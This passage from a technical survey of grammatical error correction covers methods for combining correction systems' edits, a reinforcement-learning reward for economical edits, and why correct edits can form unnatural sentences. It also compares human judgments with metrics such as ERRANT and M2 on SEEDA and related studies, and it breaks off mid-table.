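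The method can even improve the score of a single system, by switching off the types of correction it is bad at. This raised Grammarly's F0.5 from 36.3 to 37.5 and lowered its recall from 18.1 to 17.2. For LanguageTool, a free checker, F0.5 rose from 21.1 to 23.6 and recall fell from 10.0 to 8.9. The changes are small, but a checker filtered this way never corrects errors of the types switched off, even obvious ones.

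Lin and Ng (2021), in *System Combination for Grammatical Error Correction Based on Integer Programming*, simplify the choice by picking one system for each error type and using only that system's edits for that type. Their program makes all the picks together to maximise F0.5. If two systems classify the same error differently, both may supply an edit for it, and the program picks one at random. With two systems, this method scored 73.08 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with 73.18 for Kantor and colleagues using the same pair.

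Both methods set their rules in advance from average performance, so neither can adapt to a particular sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses separately for each sentence. In *Minimum Bayes' Risk Decoding for System Combination of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Raina and Gales (2023) use the systems' outputs in place of the missing reference. They score each candidate sentence against every system's output, using F0.5 or another measure as the reward, and select the candidate with the highest average. The candidates include the original outputs and sentences assembled by voting.

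Changing the reward shifts the same models' balance between precision and recall. With three GECToR models on the BEA-2019 test set, rewarding recall gave a precision of 63.47 and a recall of 65.25, while rewarding precision gave a precision of 83.40 and a recall of 49.66.

Rewarding precision also produced a better F0.5 (73.42) than rewarding F0.5 did (70.84). This is possible because the reward measures agreement with other systems, which is only a proxy for agreement with the human reference. Raina and Gales suspect that one can over-optimise this proxy. When they searched edit by edit for sentences with a higher average reward, they got their best result on CoNLL-2014 but not on their other two test sets. The evidence for over-optimisation is thin, though, because this wider search helped on all three when the reward was F0.5.

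### Choosing a whole sentence instead

A program can also pick one system's complete output and leave it unchanged. Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues (2024) call this ranking in *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*, and note that it preserves each output's internal coherence and may give more natural sentences. They compared ranking with voting, using seven systems, including fine-tuned language models and taggers.

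For the vote, an edit needed the support of at least four of the seven systems. The program applied the most popular edits first and skipped any that overlapped with an earlier one. One of the rankers was GRECO, a model that Qorib and Ng introduced in 2023 to estimate the quality of a corrected sentence. The other was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which chose among the outputs of three of the systems. On the CoNLL-2014 test set, the results were as follows (F1 is computed from the published figures):

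| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on edits | 83.7 | 45.7 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| GRECO picks a sentence | 74.4 | 54.2 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4 picks a sentence | 72.4 | 58.3 | 69.1 | 64.6 |

Combining individual edits scores higher than choosing a whole sentence under F0.5 but lower under F1, so the ranking depends on β. The same reversal occurs on the BEA-2019 development set. A developer who tunes for F0.5 therefore has a reason to combine individual edits even when good complete sentences are available.

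On the BEA-2019 test set, the seven-system vote scored 81.4, with a precision of 87.3 and a recall of 64.1. The best single system scored 74.4. As with ESC, the lead shrinks under F1, from 7.0 points to 1.4. The CoNLL-2014 figures are probably a little high, because Omelianchuk and colleagues chose the seven systems by their scores on that test set.

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) used ESC to combine eight systems and scored 81.2, just below the record, which was still 81.4. They aimed to raise recall. Their method, PoCO, first prompts GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it can, which leads it to over-correct. A smaller fine-tuned model then undoes the bad changes and fixes the errors GPT-3.5 missed. By itself, the best version of PoCO reached a precision of 78.0 and a recall of 67.8.

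Park and colleagues then used ESC to combine this version with the over-corrected GPT-3.5 output, which had a recall of 69.4. The combination's recall was 61.8, lower than that of either input. Its precision was 84.6, and its F0.5 was 78.8, up from 75.7 for PoCO alone. Even when both inputs find many errors, ESC lowers recall and raises precision.

### Rewarding economical edits in training

All these methods filter edits after a model has produced them. Reinforcement learning can build the preference into the model. The model generates several outputs, a formula gives each a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The formula can use counts and distances that ordinary training can't optimize directly.

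Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, used this to train a Chinese correction model with 4 billion parameters. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning encourages a language model to move a sentence towards wording it finds probable, so that it paraphrases text that needed little or no correction. Their reward depends on the distance between two sentences, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. It uses two quantities:

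> relative improvement = (distance from source to reference − distance from output to reference) / distance from source to reference

> efficiency = (distance from source to reference − distance from output to reference) / distance from source to output

An output that matches the reference scores 10. One that doesn't match but is closer to the reference than the source was scores 2 + 5 × improvement × efficiency, and one that is no closer scores −3. If the source was already correct, leaving it unchanged scores 2 and any change scores −2.

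Suppose a source needs four separate one-character substitutions:

| What the model changes | Improvement | Efficiency | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four errors | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Two of the errors | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| All four errors, plus one unnecessary substitution | 0.75 | 0.6 | 4.25 |
| Three of the errors, plus one unnecessary substitution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | – | −3 |

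Under this reward, fixing half the errors scores slightly higher than fixing all of them and making one unnecessary change. F0.5 produced a similar ranking for the "no a doubt" sentence in the previous section. But unlike a simple cut-off, this reward also penalizes a model for leaving a faulty sentence unchanged.

That may be why the model lost so little recall. On NACGEC, a Chinese test set, reinforcement learning raised precision from 48.73 to 57.17, while recall fell from 35.80 to 35.60. F0.5 rose from 45.45 to 50.99 and F1 from 41.3 to 43.9. Part of the gain came from extra data, since this stage used 67,000 sentences that the earlier model had not seen. When Tian and colleagues instead added those sentences to ordinary fine-tuning, precision reached 52.20 and recall 36.00. Compared with that model, the one trained with reinforcement learning had about 5 points more precision and 0.4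 points less recall.

So training for precision doesn't have to reduce recall as much as raising a cut-off does. But the reward still depends on a single reference. If the model rewrites a clumsy sentence well, but the result is further from the reference than the source was, the reward is −3, the same as for making the sentence worse.

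## Why can correct edits add up to an unnatural sentence?

An edit can be right in its own place and still belong to a poor sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues found a clear case while building SEEDA, a dataset in which three native English speakers judged corrections of CoNLL-2014 essays both edit by edit and as whole sentences in context. One learner's question begins "Do one who suffered from this disease" and ends "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives?" Two systems corrected it like this:

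| Source | Output A | Output B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do | Should | Does |
| one | someone | someone |
| suffered | suffered | suffers |
| of infrom | or inform | from |
| *Rank when judged by edits* | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| *Rank when judged as a sentence* | 1 | 5 (last) |

Output B reads, "Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?" All of its edits are good corrections. "Does" agrees with "someone", "suffers" puts the illness in the present, and "keep it a secret from" is idiomatic English.

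The neighbouring sentences show why Output B came last. The one before is "It is hereditary", and the one after goes on to what "is also ones duty". The learner was asking what a patient ought to do, and gave two options. Output B drops the option of informing the relatives and turns the sentence into a question about whether patients actually keep the disease secret. It is good English on its own, so its main fault is that it loses the learner's question and the link to the next sentence. Changing "Does" to "Should" would fix most of this, but "Does" is just as correct a replacement for "Do" when that edit is considered alone.

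Judgments of edits and judgments of whole sentences often diverge. Kobayashi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When annotators repeated the same task, they agreed with themselves at 0.61 for edits and 0.71 for sentences. Between the two tasks, the same annotators agreed with themselves at only 0.36, so inconsistency within each task can't explain the whole gap. Some of it may come from F0.5, the formula the researchers used to turn the edit judgments into rankings. The gap mostly disappears when the judgments are used to rank whole systems.

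A system that assembles a sentence from separately chosen edits can go wrong in four ways.

### Some edits only work together

The two edits that turn "in the night" into "at night" work only as a pair. Paired edits can also be far apart, as in "not only ... but also", an example from *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (Xiao, Wang and Lan, 2026).

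*CLEME* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method of scoring against several references, gives a harder case. The source sentence is "If not their family then who else that are willing to do that?" One of ten annotators changed the opening to "If family do not help then who else" by inserting "family do" before "not" and replacing "their family" with "help". The insertion alone gives "If family do not their family then", and the replacement alone gives "If not help then".

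SEEDA's annotators needed a special rule for edits that depend on each other. In one example from their instructions, one edit deletes "law's" and another inserts "of the law" elsewhere. The annotators labelled each edit separately, but counted them as valid only if both were present. The usual scorers have no such rule. Suppose a reference records the change from "in the night" to "at night" as two edits, one replacing "in" with "at" and one deleting "the". A system that writes "at the night" makes only the first edit, but its scores for that phrase are a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F0.5 of 0.83, while a system that leaves the phrase unchanged gets an F0.5 of 0.

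A confidence cut-off can easily split a pair of edits. At an F0.5 of 0.70, the threshold is 56%, so a system that is 60% confident in one edit and 52% confident in the other should keep the first and discard the second.

Xiao and colleagues note that taggers often treat their labels as independent given the source, and have difficulty coordinating corrections that involve several words or separate places. ESC has a similar limitation because the conflict check that Qorib and colleagues built into it detects only overlaps and competing insertions, so it does not link "not only" to a "but also" ten words later.

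### Two good rewrites can make a bad mixture

Sometimes each system's correction is coherent, but the combination takes a part of each. Ye and colleagues give a source containing "the young people without marrige", which one reference corrects to "unmarried young people" and another to "young people who are unmarried". Both are good, but a program that takes the word before the noun from one and the phrase after it from the other produces "unmarried young people who are unmarried". A check for overlaps finds no conflict because the two edits change different words.

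M2 and ERRANT partly guard against this because they score against one reference at a time, and a mixture of two references fully matches neither. One version of CLEME counts a correction as correct if it matches any reference at that place, so it would accept both halves of the doubled phrase. This leniency is often harmless. In another of Ye and colleagues' examples, a system takes "ways that can" from one reference and "and" from the other, and the resulting sentence is fine.

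The risk is greatest when one system's vote is enough to accept an edit, a setting that Grammarly's engineers warned could leave incoherent edits in the text. Raina and Gales found a related result when they searched for the best combination of edits from three systems. Including edits that only one system had proposed lowered the score, so they restricted the search to edits proposed by at least two. They suspect the extra edits were spurious, but their scores can't distinguish that explanation from incoherence.

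### Some improvements need reordering

To move a phrase, an edit-based system has to delete it in one place and insert it in another. For example, changing "the law's purpose" to "the purpose of the law" requires deleting "law's" and inserting "of the law". If the system makes only the deletion, the result is "the purpose", which no longer mentions the law but is grammatical, so a later grammar check would find nothing to fix. If it makes only the insertion, the result is "the law's purpose of the law".

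The fluent version of the badly tangled JFLEG sentence from the first section replaces the adverb "well" after "impression" with the adjective "good" before it, a change that no single local edit makes.

Fluent rewrites also tend to divide up a sentence differently from one another. Ye and colleagues measured the share of one annotator's edits that crossed the boundaries of the stretches another annotator had corrected. For experts, the share was 0.9% with minimal edits and 4.8% with fluency edits. For non-experts, it was 1.8% and 7.8%. These shares are small, but edits that cross such boundaries are hard to compare or combine one by one.

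*TemplateGEC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes taggers as good at finding errors but less fluent in their output, partly because they depend on a fixed list of operations. A system that generates the whole sentence can reorder it freely. But if an ensemble then breaks that output into edits and votes on them, it can keep some of the edits that make up a reordering and drop others.

### Votes split among natural phrasings

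Here is an invented example. The source is "Despite of he was tired, he went." The reference is "Despite being tired, he went", which makes two edits: it deletes "of" and replaces "he was" with "being". Four systems correct the sentence, and a voting rule keeps any edit with at least three votes:

| System | Output | Edits | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Despite being tired, he went. | delete "of"; "he was" to "being" | 1.00 |
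| 2 | Despite feeling tired, he went. | delete "of"; "he was" to "feeling" | 0.50 |
| 3 | Despite his tiredness, he went. | delete "of"; "he was tired" to "his tiredness" | 0.50 |
| 4 | Although he was tired, he went. | "Despite of" to "Although" | 0.00 |
| Vote | Despite he was tired, he went. | delete "of" | 0.83 |

All four systems wrote a grammatical sentence, but the vote produced an ungrammatical one. Three systems deleted "of", but each followed "Despite" with different words, so only the deletion survived the vote. The combined sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F0.5 of 0.83, higher than three of the four grammatical sentences scored.

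System 4's score of zero depends on how the scorer divides its edit. If the scorer treats changing "Despite" to "Although" and deleting "of" as separate edits, the deletion counts as a match and the sentence scores 0.50, still well below the voted sentence's score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the candidate that agrees best with all the systems, can also choose the voted sentence. Suppose that sentence is one of the candidates and F0.5 measures agreement. The voted sentence scores 0.83 against each of the first three systems and 0 against the fourth, an average of 0.63. Each of the first three outputs averages only 0.50, even counting its perfect score against itself.

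Real votes behave similarly. Goto and colleagues, who vote on eight outputs from one language model, expect grammatical repairs to recur across outputs while fluent rewrites vary. They use this difference to prevent over-correction. One of their sentences says that "students can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling" when "the semester start". With a minimum of four votes, the output has "starts", "can't", "the beach" and "traveling", but with a minimum of seven, it keeps only "starts".

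The reference changes "start" to "starts" and "away from" to "over", so the seven-vote output also has an F0.5 of 0.83. The four-vote output makes three edits that the reference lacks and scores 0.28. The stricter vote mostly worked as intended, since "can't" and the American spelling were unnecessary. But it also dropped the article before "beach", and the list arguably read better with it.

The best minimum number of votes depends on the kinds of edits in the references. Goto and colleagues chose it on development data for three untuned models. It was all eight votes for every model on CWEB-G, whose sentences contain few errors, but only one, two or three on JFLEG, where annotators had also made fluency edits. They selected the JFLEG values with GLEU, a score based on short word sequences that an output shares with the references.

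The German results may also contain some evidence of broken-up corrections. Accepting edits more strictly normally increases precision, but voting lowered both precision and recall for two models, compared with choosing one whole output. For Qwen3-8B, precision fell from 62.5 to 57.1 and recall from 38.2 to 30.7. For Gemma 3, precision fell from 58.3 to 57.6 and recall from 52.6 to 39.6. Llama 3.1 showed the usual pattern of higher precision and lower recall. Fragments of larger corrections would explain the Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 results, since a fragment doesn't match the complete edit in the reference, but a weakness in the tool that extracts German edits could also explain them.

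### A sum over edits has no place for pairs

Let v(A) be how much a set of edits A improves the source, with v = 0 for making no edits. A score that adds up a fixed weight w for each edit has the form:

> v(A) = sum of w(e) over every edit e in A

For two edits a and b, this means v(a and b) = v(a) + v(b), so the benefit of b is the same whether or not the system also makes a.

Correcting "in the night" to "at night" takes two edits, changing "in" to "at" and deleting "the". Suppose the full correction is worth 1 and each edit alone is worth −1, because "at the night" and "in night" are both worse than the original. An additive score gives the full correction −1 − 1 = −2. Whenever both edits have negative values on their own, their sum is negative too, whatever the exact numbers.

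Representing this case takes an extra term for pairs:

> v(A) = sum of w(e) over edits + sum of w(e, f) over pairs of edits

For "at night", each edit is worth −1 alone and the two together are worth 1, so the pair term is 3 (−1 − 1 + 3 = 1). The pair term is negative for two rival rewrites. For example, if each is worth 1 alone and a mixture of them is worth −1, the pair term is −3. Some corrections would need terms for three or more edits.

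F0.5 is a ratio that depends only on the number of matches, the number of edits the system made and the number of edits in the reference. The first two are sums over the system's edits, so F0.5 has no pair term either. With one reference, any two outputs with the same number of edits and the same number of matches get the same score, however well or badly their edits fit together.

The reference contains some information about which edits belong together, because a person wrote it as a whole sentence. A system that matches all of its edits produces a sentence as natural as the reference. The sentence can read unnaturally when the system matches only some of them, but F0.5 still gives credit for each match.

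Adding pair terms to a system like ESC would give it much more to learn. Its 54 edit types can form 1,485 different pairs, even before accounting for which systems proposed each edit. Many of those pairs would be too rare in ESC's 4,384 training sentences for a reliable estimate.

### How often do edits depend on each other?

Correct edits usually don't add up to an unnatural sentence. For 1,000 sentences sampled from a version of CoNLL-2014 with ten references, Ye and colleagues had three annotators judge whether correcting one part of a sentence affected how another part should be corrected. The annotators called 91%, 94% and 91% of the pairs of corrections independent, with moderate agreement (0.39 to 0.43).

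Choosing edits separately is probably a reasonable approximation, because a misspelling at the start of a sentence has little to do with a missing article at the end. This also helps explain why systems that work this way do so well.

However, the share of sentences with dependent corrections can be much larger than the share of dependent pairs. Four corrections form six pairs. If 8% of pairs are dependent, and dependence in one pair doesn't affect the others, about 39% of sentences with four corrections contain at least one dependent pair. This estimate is rough because dependent pairs probably cluster in the worst sentences. Ye and colleagues also merged overlapping edits before checking pairs for dependence, which removed some of the closest dependencies.

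### How much of the dependence can systems restore?

Several techniques let a system account for some of these connections. The simplest is to make repeated passes, as GECToR does. If the first pass produces "Despite he was tired", the second can detect that a clause follows "Despite" and fix the error.

This works when a half-finished correction leaves a visible error, but not with "the purpose", where the first edit has already removed the visible error. GECToR also makes most of its corrections in the first pass. In the voting method described in the previous section, each model finishes all its passes before the vote, so no model checks the combined sentence.

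Training can make later passes more useful. The tagger in *Type-Driven Multi-Turn Corrections* learns to use connections between types of error. In Li and colleagues' comparison, its F0.5 score is 72.9 on the BEA-2019 test set, against 72.4 for GECToR, and 67.0 on CoNLL-2014, against 65.3. These gains are modest, and F0.5 doesn't measure how natural the corrected sentences are.

Another option is to judge each edit in context. EditScorer, a 2022 system, scores an edit using a neural network's representation of the candidate sentence, so it can distinguish "at" before "night" from "at" before "the night". Qorib and Ng (2023), in *System Combination via Quality Estimation for Grammatical Error Correction*, compared it with ESC using the same base systems. EditScorer scored slightly higher on the BEA-2019 test set (80.05 to 79.90) and lower on CoNLL-2014 (68.25 to 69.51). After reading the outputs,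 Qorib and Ng judged both methods "too optimized toward picking the correct edits", which can make a sentence unnatural. Context improves the estimate for each edit, but the program still has to choose edits that work together.

Xiao and colleagues group linked edits instead. They find edits that often occur together in corrected text, train a classifier to recognise similar pairs, and merge linked edits that are close enough in the sentence into groups that the program treats as units. On CoNLL-2014, applying whole groups improved two automatic quality scores in fewer steps than applying single edits, even in random order. Part of the advantage may come from making several changes in one step. The method ranks the edits in an existing correction by importance, so it can keep "look forward" together, but it can't add an edit that the original system missed.

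Scoring complete sentences does the most to account for how edits affect each other. Qorib and Ng's GRECO model takes the source and a candidate correction together. It estimates the probability that each word is right and that nothing is missing from each gap between words, then multiplies these probabilities to score the candidate. Because the network processes the whole candidate, one edit can change the estimates for words elsewhere in the sentence.

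GRECO can also build new sentences by adding several systems' edits from left to right and keeping the most promising partial corrections. If it keeps only one, it may reject the first of two edits that depend on each other before trying the second. Keeping 16 raised F0.5 from 66.84 to 69.23 on CoNLL-2014, but only from 76.77 to 76.83 on the BEA-2019 test set. Qorib and Ng attribute the larger gain on CoNLL-2014 to its having more edits per sentence. That fits with edits interacting more in heavily corrected sentences, although a wider search can help for other reasons.

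A program can avoid mixtures completely by choosing one system's finished sentence, but then it has to accept that sentence's mistakes. Goto and colleagues compared this with voting on edits, using F0.5 and three language models:

| Test set | Model | One whole output | Vote on edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWEB-G | Gemma 2 | 33.1 | 42.7 |
| CWEB-G | Llama 3.1 | 22.8 | 36.9 |
| CWEB-G | Qwen3 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
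| JFLEG | Gemma 2 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| JFLEG | Llama 3.1 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| JFLEG | Qwen3 | 72.5 | 70.6 |

Voting does much better than choosing a whole output on CWEB-G, where every candidate may contain some unnecessary change. On JFLEG, choosing a whole output does better for two of the three models. For those two, the two methods' GLEU scores are within 0.3 points of each other.

GRECO's sentences were the most fluent in Qorib and Ng's comparison, as measured by a language model's estimate of how predictable the text was. They became less fluent when Qorib and Ng added a bonus for edits with more votes. But GRECO is still trained to rank candidates with a higher F0.5 above those with a lower one, and its word and gap labels come from comparing candidates with a single reference. Qorib and Ng also assume that an ideal quality score rises whenever a correct edit is added to any version of the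 sentence, but this is not true when edits depend on each other. In the invented example, GRECO would be trained to rank "Despite he was tired, he went" above "Although he was tired, he went".

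## Which corrections do people prefer?

In an invented example, F0.5 scores the ungrammatical "Despite he was tired, he went" above "Although he was tired, he went". To test whether the score also disagrees with people about real corrections, researchers have asked people to compare several corrections of the same sentence. People have usually preferred fluent corrections of learners' writing to minimal ones, and in one study they ranked a leading voting ensemble near the bottom. That low rank is weaker evidence against edit-by-edit correction than it seems.

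### Fluent and minimal corrections by people

For their 2016 study, Sakaguchi and colleagues collected eight new corrections of almost every sentence in the CoNLL-2014 test set. Experts wrote two minimal and two fluent corrections, and crowdworkers wrote two more of each kind. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and another expert checked each expert correction.

A separate group of crowdworkers then ranked corrections of 300 of these sentences, along with the uncorrected sentence and one of the official CoNLL-2014 references. The instructions were to rank by grammaticality and by how well each version kept the original meaning. Sakaguchi and colleagues deliberately left "grammaticality" undefined. They converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating method that works from head-to-head results, so a version scores higher the more reliably it beats the others:

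| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Experts' fluent correction | 1.164 |
| Crowdworkers' fluent correction | 0.976 |
| Official reference | 0.540 |
| Experts' minimal correction | 0.265 |
| Crowdworkers' minimal correction | −0.020 |
| Uncorrected sentence | −2.925 |

The two fluent versions are statistically tied, and both are clearly ahead of the rest. The largest gap is between the uncorrected sentence and everything else. The experts' minimal corrections score 78% of the way from the uncorrected sentence to the best version, so on this scale most of the benefit comes from fixing plain errors.

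People may prefer fluent corrections partly because those corrections are more thorough. The official references contain more changes than the new minimal corrections, and they also ranked higher. An annotator trying to change as little as possible may leave in things that a reader would call errors.

The study also tested which references bring automatic scores closest to human judgment. It used the outputs of the twelve CoNLL-2014 systems and the human ranking by Grundkiewicz and colleagues. One of the scores was GLEU, which rewards word sequences shared with a reference and penalises any that the reference changed but the output left alone. Here is the agreement with the human ranking (Spearman's ρ):

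| References | GLEU | M2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two official references | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Two expert minimal corrections | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Two expert fluent corrections | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The 0.82 was the best result for any combination of score and references, and Sakaguchi and colleagues used it to argue that the field should aim for fluency. It supports that argument only weakly, because the expert minimal corrections did nearly as well with GLEU and slightly better with M2, and differences this small mean little with a dozen systems. Even the best combination ranked six systems three places away from where people had ranked them. When crowdworkers ranked the same systems, their order agreed with the experts' at 0.92, and no system's rank differed by more than two places.

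### The rewriting that early systems didn't do

The 2014 systems rarely rewrote anything, so rankings of their output couldn't show how people feel about machine rewriting. The four systems in the JFLEG study, three of them newer, didn't rewrite much more. Each made at most five fluency corrections in the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues examined.

People and systems differed most clearly on sentences that sounded awkward. People made fluency edits, which recast the sentence, in 38% of these sentences, while the systems made them in 2% to 8%. The best system made minimal edits, or small repairs, as often as people did, in 82% of the awkward sentences.

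The paper also reports a ranking, by two of its authors, of six versions of each of 150 JFLEG sentences. On TrueSkill, the human correction scored 2.60 and the uncorrected sentence −1.64. The best system, a neural translation model from Cambridge, scored 0.21 and changed 74% of the sentences. AMU, a system whose developers had tuned it to M2, scored −0.46 and changed 56%.

M2 had ranked these two systems in the opposite order on the CoNLL-2014 test set, whose references make minimal edits. AMU scored highest of the four systems with 49.5, and the Cambridge model came third with 39.9. The reversal suggests that a lead on minimal references doesn't carry over to text that needs more rewriting. But the test sets also differ in their writers and number of errors, and AMU's score was statistically tied with two of the other systems.

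### Fifteen versions of the same essays

SEEDA is a better test because it includes a system that rewrites freely. Kobayashi and colleagues collected the output of 12 systems on the CoNLL-2014 essays: eight sequence-to-sequence systems, three taggers, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model given two worked examples in its prompt. The taggers include GECToR-BERT, a single model, and GECToR-ens, the ensemble by Tarnavskyi and colleagues, which chooses edits by a vote among its models. SEEDA also includes the uncorrected text and two expert human corrections from the 2016 study, one minimal and one fluent.

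SEEDA's three annotators each judged the same 200 sets of up to five sentences in two ways. In the first, they ranked whole sentences in context from best to worst and decided for themselves what "best" meant. In the second, they marked the errors in the source, accepted or rejected each edit, and recorded which errors the edits fixed. The researchers then calculated F0.5 from these labels instead of from a reference correction, and ranked the sentences by score.

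In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) later worked out how ERRANT ranks the same outputs, leaving out the uncorrected text. The table puts their ranks next to the human scores, with human ranks in brackets:

| Version | Judged as whole sentences | Judged by edits | ERRANT's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent human correction | 0.992 (1) | 0.679 (1) | 14 |
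| GPT-3.5 | 0.743 (2) | 0.583 (2) | 12 |
| T5 | 0.179 (3) | 0.097 (4) | 6 |
| TransGEC | 0.175 (4) | 0.173 (3) | 5 |
| Minimal human correction | 0.067 (5) | 0.078 (5) | 13 |
| BERT-fuse | 0.023 (6) | 0.064 (7) | 3 |
| Riken-Tohoku | −0.001 (7) | 0.067 (6) | 1 |
| PIE | −0.034 (8) | −0.084 (9) | 8 |
| LM-Critic | −0.163 (9) | −0.097 (11) | 9 |
| TemplateGEC | −0.168 (10) | −0.211 (13) | 10 |
| GECToR-BERT | −0.178 (11) | −0.092 (10) | 7 |
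| UEDIN-MS | −0.179 (12) | −0.076 (8) | 2 |
| GECToR-ens | −0.234 (13) | −0.154 (12) | 4 |
| BART | −0.300 (14) | −0.231 (14) | 11 |
| Uncorrected text | −0.992 (15) | −0.797 (15) | – |

People ranked the fluent human correction and GPT-3.5 far ahead of everything else, while ERRANT ranked them last and third from last. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same disagreement with M2, which also gave low scores to the human corrections and GPT-3.5.

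The two fluent versions also ranked highest when people judged only the edits. People who reviewed each change separately mostly accepted the changes as improvements. This suggests that ERRANT's problem with fluent text comes more from the references than from evaluating edits.

The minimal human correction supports the same conclusion. People ranked it fifth, but it came second from last by ERRANT score. Over-correction can't explain that low placing, because its writers had instructions to change as little as possible. Most likely, they often fixed an error differently from the two official annotators. A system trained on the official kind of correction has an advantage here over a careful human editor.

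### How two outputs turned a correlation negative

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one. Kobayashi and colleagues first calculated it for 12 of the versions, leaving out the uncorrected text, GPT-3.5 and the fluent human correction. They then added some of these back. They compared ERRANT and M2, which score edits, with people's edit-based judgments, and the other three metrics with people's whole-sentence judgments:

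| Metric | 12 versions | With the uncorrected text | With the two fluent versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERRANT | 0.697 | 0.925 | −0.502 |
| M2 | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.239 |
| GLEU | 0.847 | 0.957 | −0.039 |
| SOME | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| IMPARA | 0.911 | 0.975 | 0.932 |

SOME and IMPARA are reference-free metrics that use trained neural networks to score a correction from only the source and the output. Both work well on the fluent versions. The other three metrics compare the output with references, and their correlations drop sharply on the fluent versions.

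Pearson's correlation is very sensitive to extreme points, and it drops to −0.502 because the two added fluent versions are at the top of the human scale and near the bottom of ERRANT's. The negative value therefore doesn't show that ERRANT ranks systems backwards. Adding the uncorrected text raises the correlation, because people and ERRANT both put it last. Spearman's ρ, which uses only ranks, falls from 0.671 to 0.051 when the fluent versions are added, so the two rankings are then almost unrelated.

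ERRANT is better at comparing similar systems. For the eleven systems other than GPT-3.5, ERRANT's ranks in the SEEDA table have a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with people's judgments of edits and 0.29 with their judgments of whole sentences. These figures are rough because several of the systems are statistically tied. But they suggest that ERRANT is somewhat useful for comparing the edits of two conventional systems, and much less useful for comparing how their sentences read.

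Ryu and colleagues compared ERRANT's scores with people's preferences on individual pairs of sentences. When one sentence came from a rewriting source, such as GPT-3.5 or the fluent human correction, and the other from a traditional system, ERRANT agreed with people's edit-based preference only 39.8% of the time. When both came from traditional systems, it agreed 53.8% of the time. With whole-sentence preferences, the figures were 42.0% and 55.7%. A figure below 50% may overstate how often ERRANT scores the worse sentence higher, since it also gives many pairs equal scores, such as when neither output matches a reference edit and both get zero. Even so, 53.8% is a poor result for pairs from traditional systems, which ERRANT is supposed to be good at comparing.

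Kobayashi and colleagues tried adding 11 minimal references and three fluent ones, but ERRANT's correlation rose only from −0.502 to −0.460, and M2's from −0.239 to −0.149. GLEU's rose more, from −0.039 to 0.275. Choshen and Abend estimate that a short sentence has over a thousand valid corrections, so it isn't surprising that 14 extra references help so little. Kobayashi and colleagues also suspect that programs have difficulty dividing a heavily rewritten sentence into sensible edits.

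Part of the trouble is that ERRANT requires edits to match the reference exactly. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Its method measures how much each edit changes a neural network's representation of the sentence, then pairs edits in the output with edits in the reference that have similar effects. Two different replacements for the same bad verb can therefore count as nearly the same correction. This brought the metric closer to people's edit judgments on SEEDA, and the gains were clearest when the fluent versions were included. A metric can therefore compare edits with a reference and still score rewriting more fairly than ERRANT does.

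### Why did the voting ensemble rank so low?

GECToR-ens ranked fourth of 14 by ERRANT score, but 13th of 15 when people judged whole sentences, below the single model GECToR-BERT. When people judged only the edits, it still came 12th, again below GECToR-BERT. This suggests that its low rank was not mainly due to voting combining good edits into unnatural sentences. If it had been, judging the edits separately should have helped it much more.

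Missed errors are a more likely reason. Voting discards edits that only some of the models propose, including many good ones, and readers notice the errors that remain.

At first it seems odd that this could hurt the ensemble in the edit judgments, because those also used F0.5, which favours caution. The explanation may be that people accept many edits that a reference doesn't contain. Take an invented example with 100 errors:

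| System | Edits made | Edits in the reference | F0.5 by reference | Edits people accept | F0.5 by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting ensemble | 45 | 36 | 0.64 | 43 | 0.77 |
| Single model | 60 | 40 | 0.59 | 54 | 0.79 |

The ensemble scores higher than the single model against the reference because a third of the single model's edits match nothing in it. When people accept nine in ten of those edits, the single model scores higher under the same formula. If something like this happened in SEEDA, the ensemble's low rank is evidence that it corrects too little, and we can infer little from it about whether voting breaks up sentences.

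The mismatch also occurs with UEDIN-MS, which generates whole sentences rather than edits. It fell even further, from second by ERRANT to 12th by people's whole-sentence judgments. The tagger PIE ranked eighth by both measures.

These rankings should be treated with some caution for other reasons too. All the essays come from students at one university in Singapore, who wrote about genetic testing or social media. SEEDA reuses the two human corrections from the 2016 study, so it confirms the preference for fluent corrections with new judges but not new corrections. The researchers also favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed, which is efficient but exaggerates the usual differences between them.

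Agreement among the three annotators was modest, at 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.28 for edits. This casts little doubt on the fluent versions' wide lead, but more on the ranking of GECToR-ens and GECToR-BERT, whose whole-sentence scores differ by only 0.056.

### Fluent corrections that change the meaning

A single ranking can hide a trade-off. People may like a sentence because it reads well even though it no longer expresses what the learner meant, and SEEDA's annotators combined both considerations in one judgment. Östling and colleagues asked about them separately in their study of Swedish learner sentences. Besides the rule-based program Granska and a neural translation system, they tested GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, with two examples in its prompt. They also included two human rewrites. The writer of the "fluent" version stayed close to the original, and the writer of the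 "free" version could change as much as needed. The average ratings, from 1 to 4, were:

| Version | Grammaticality | Fluency | Meaning |
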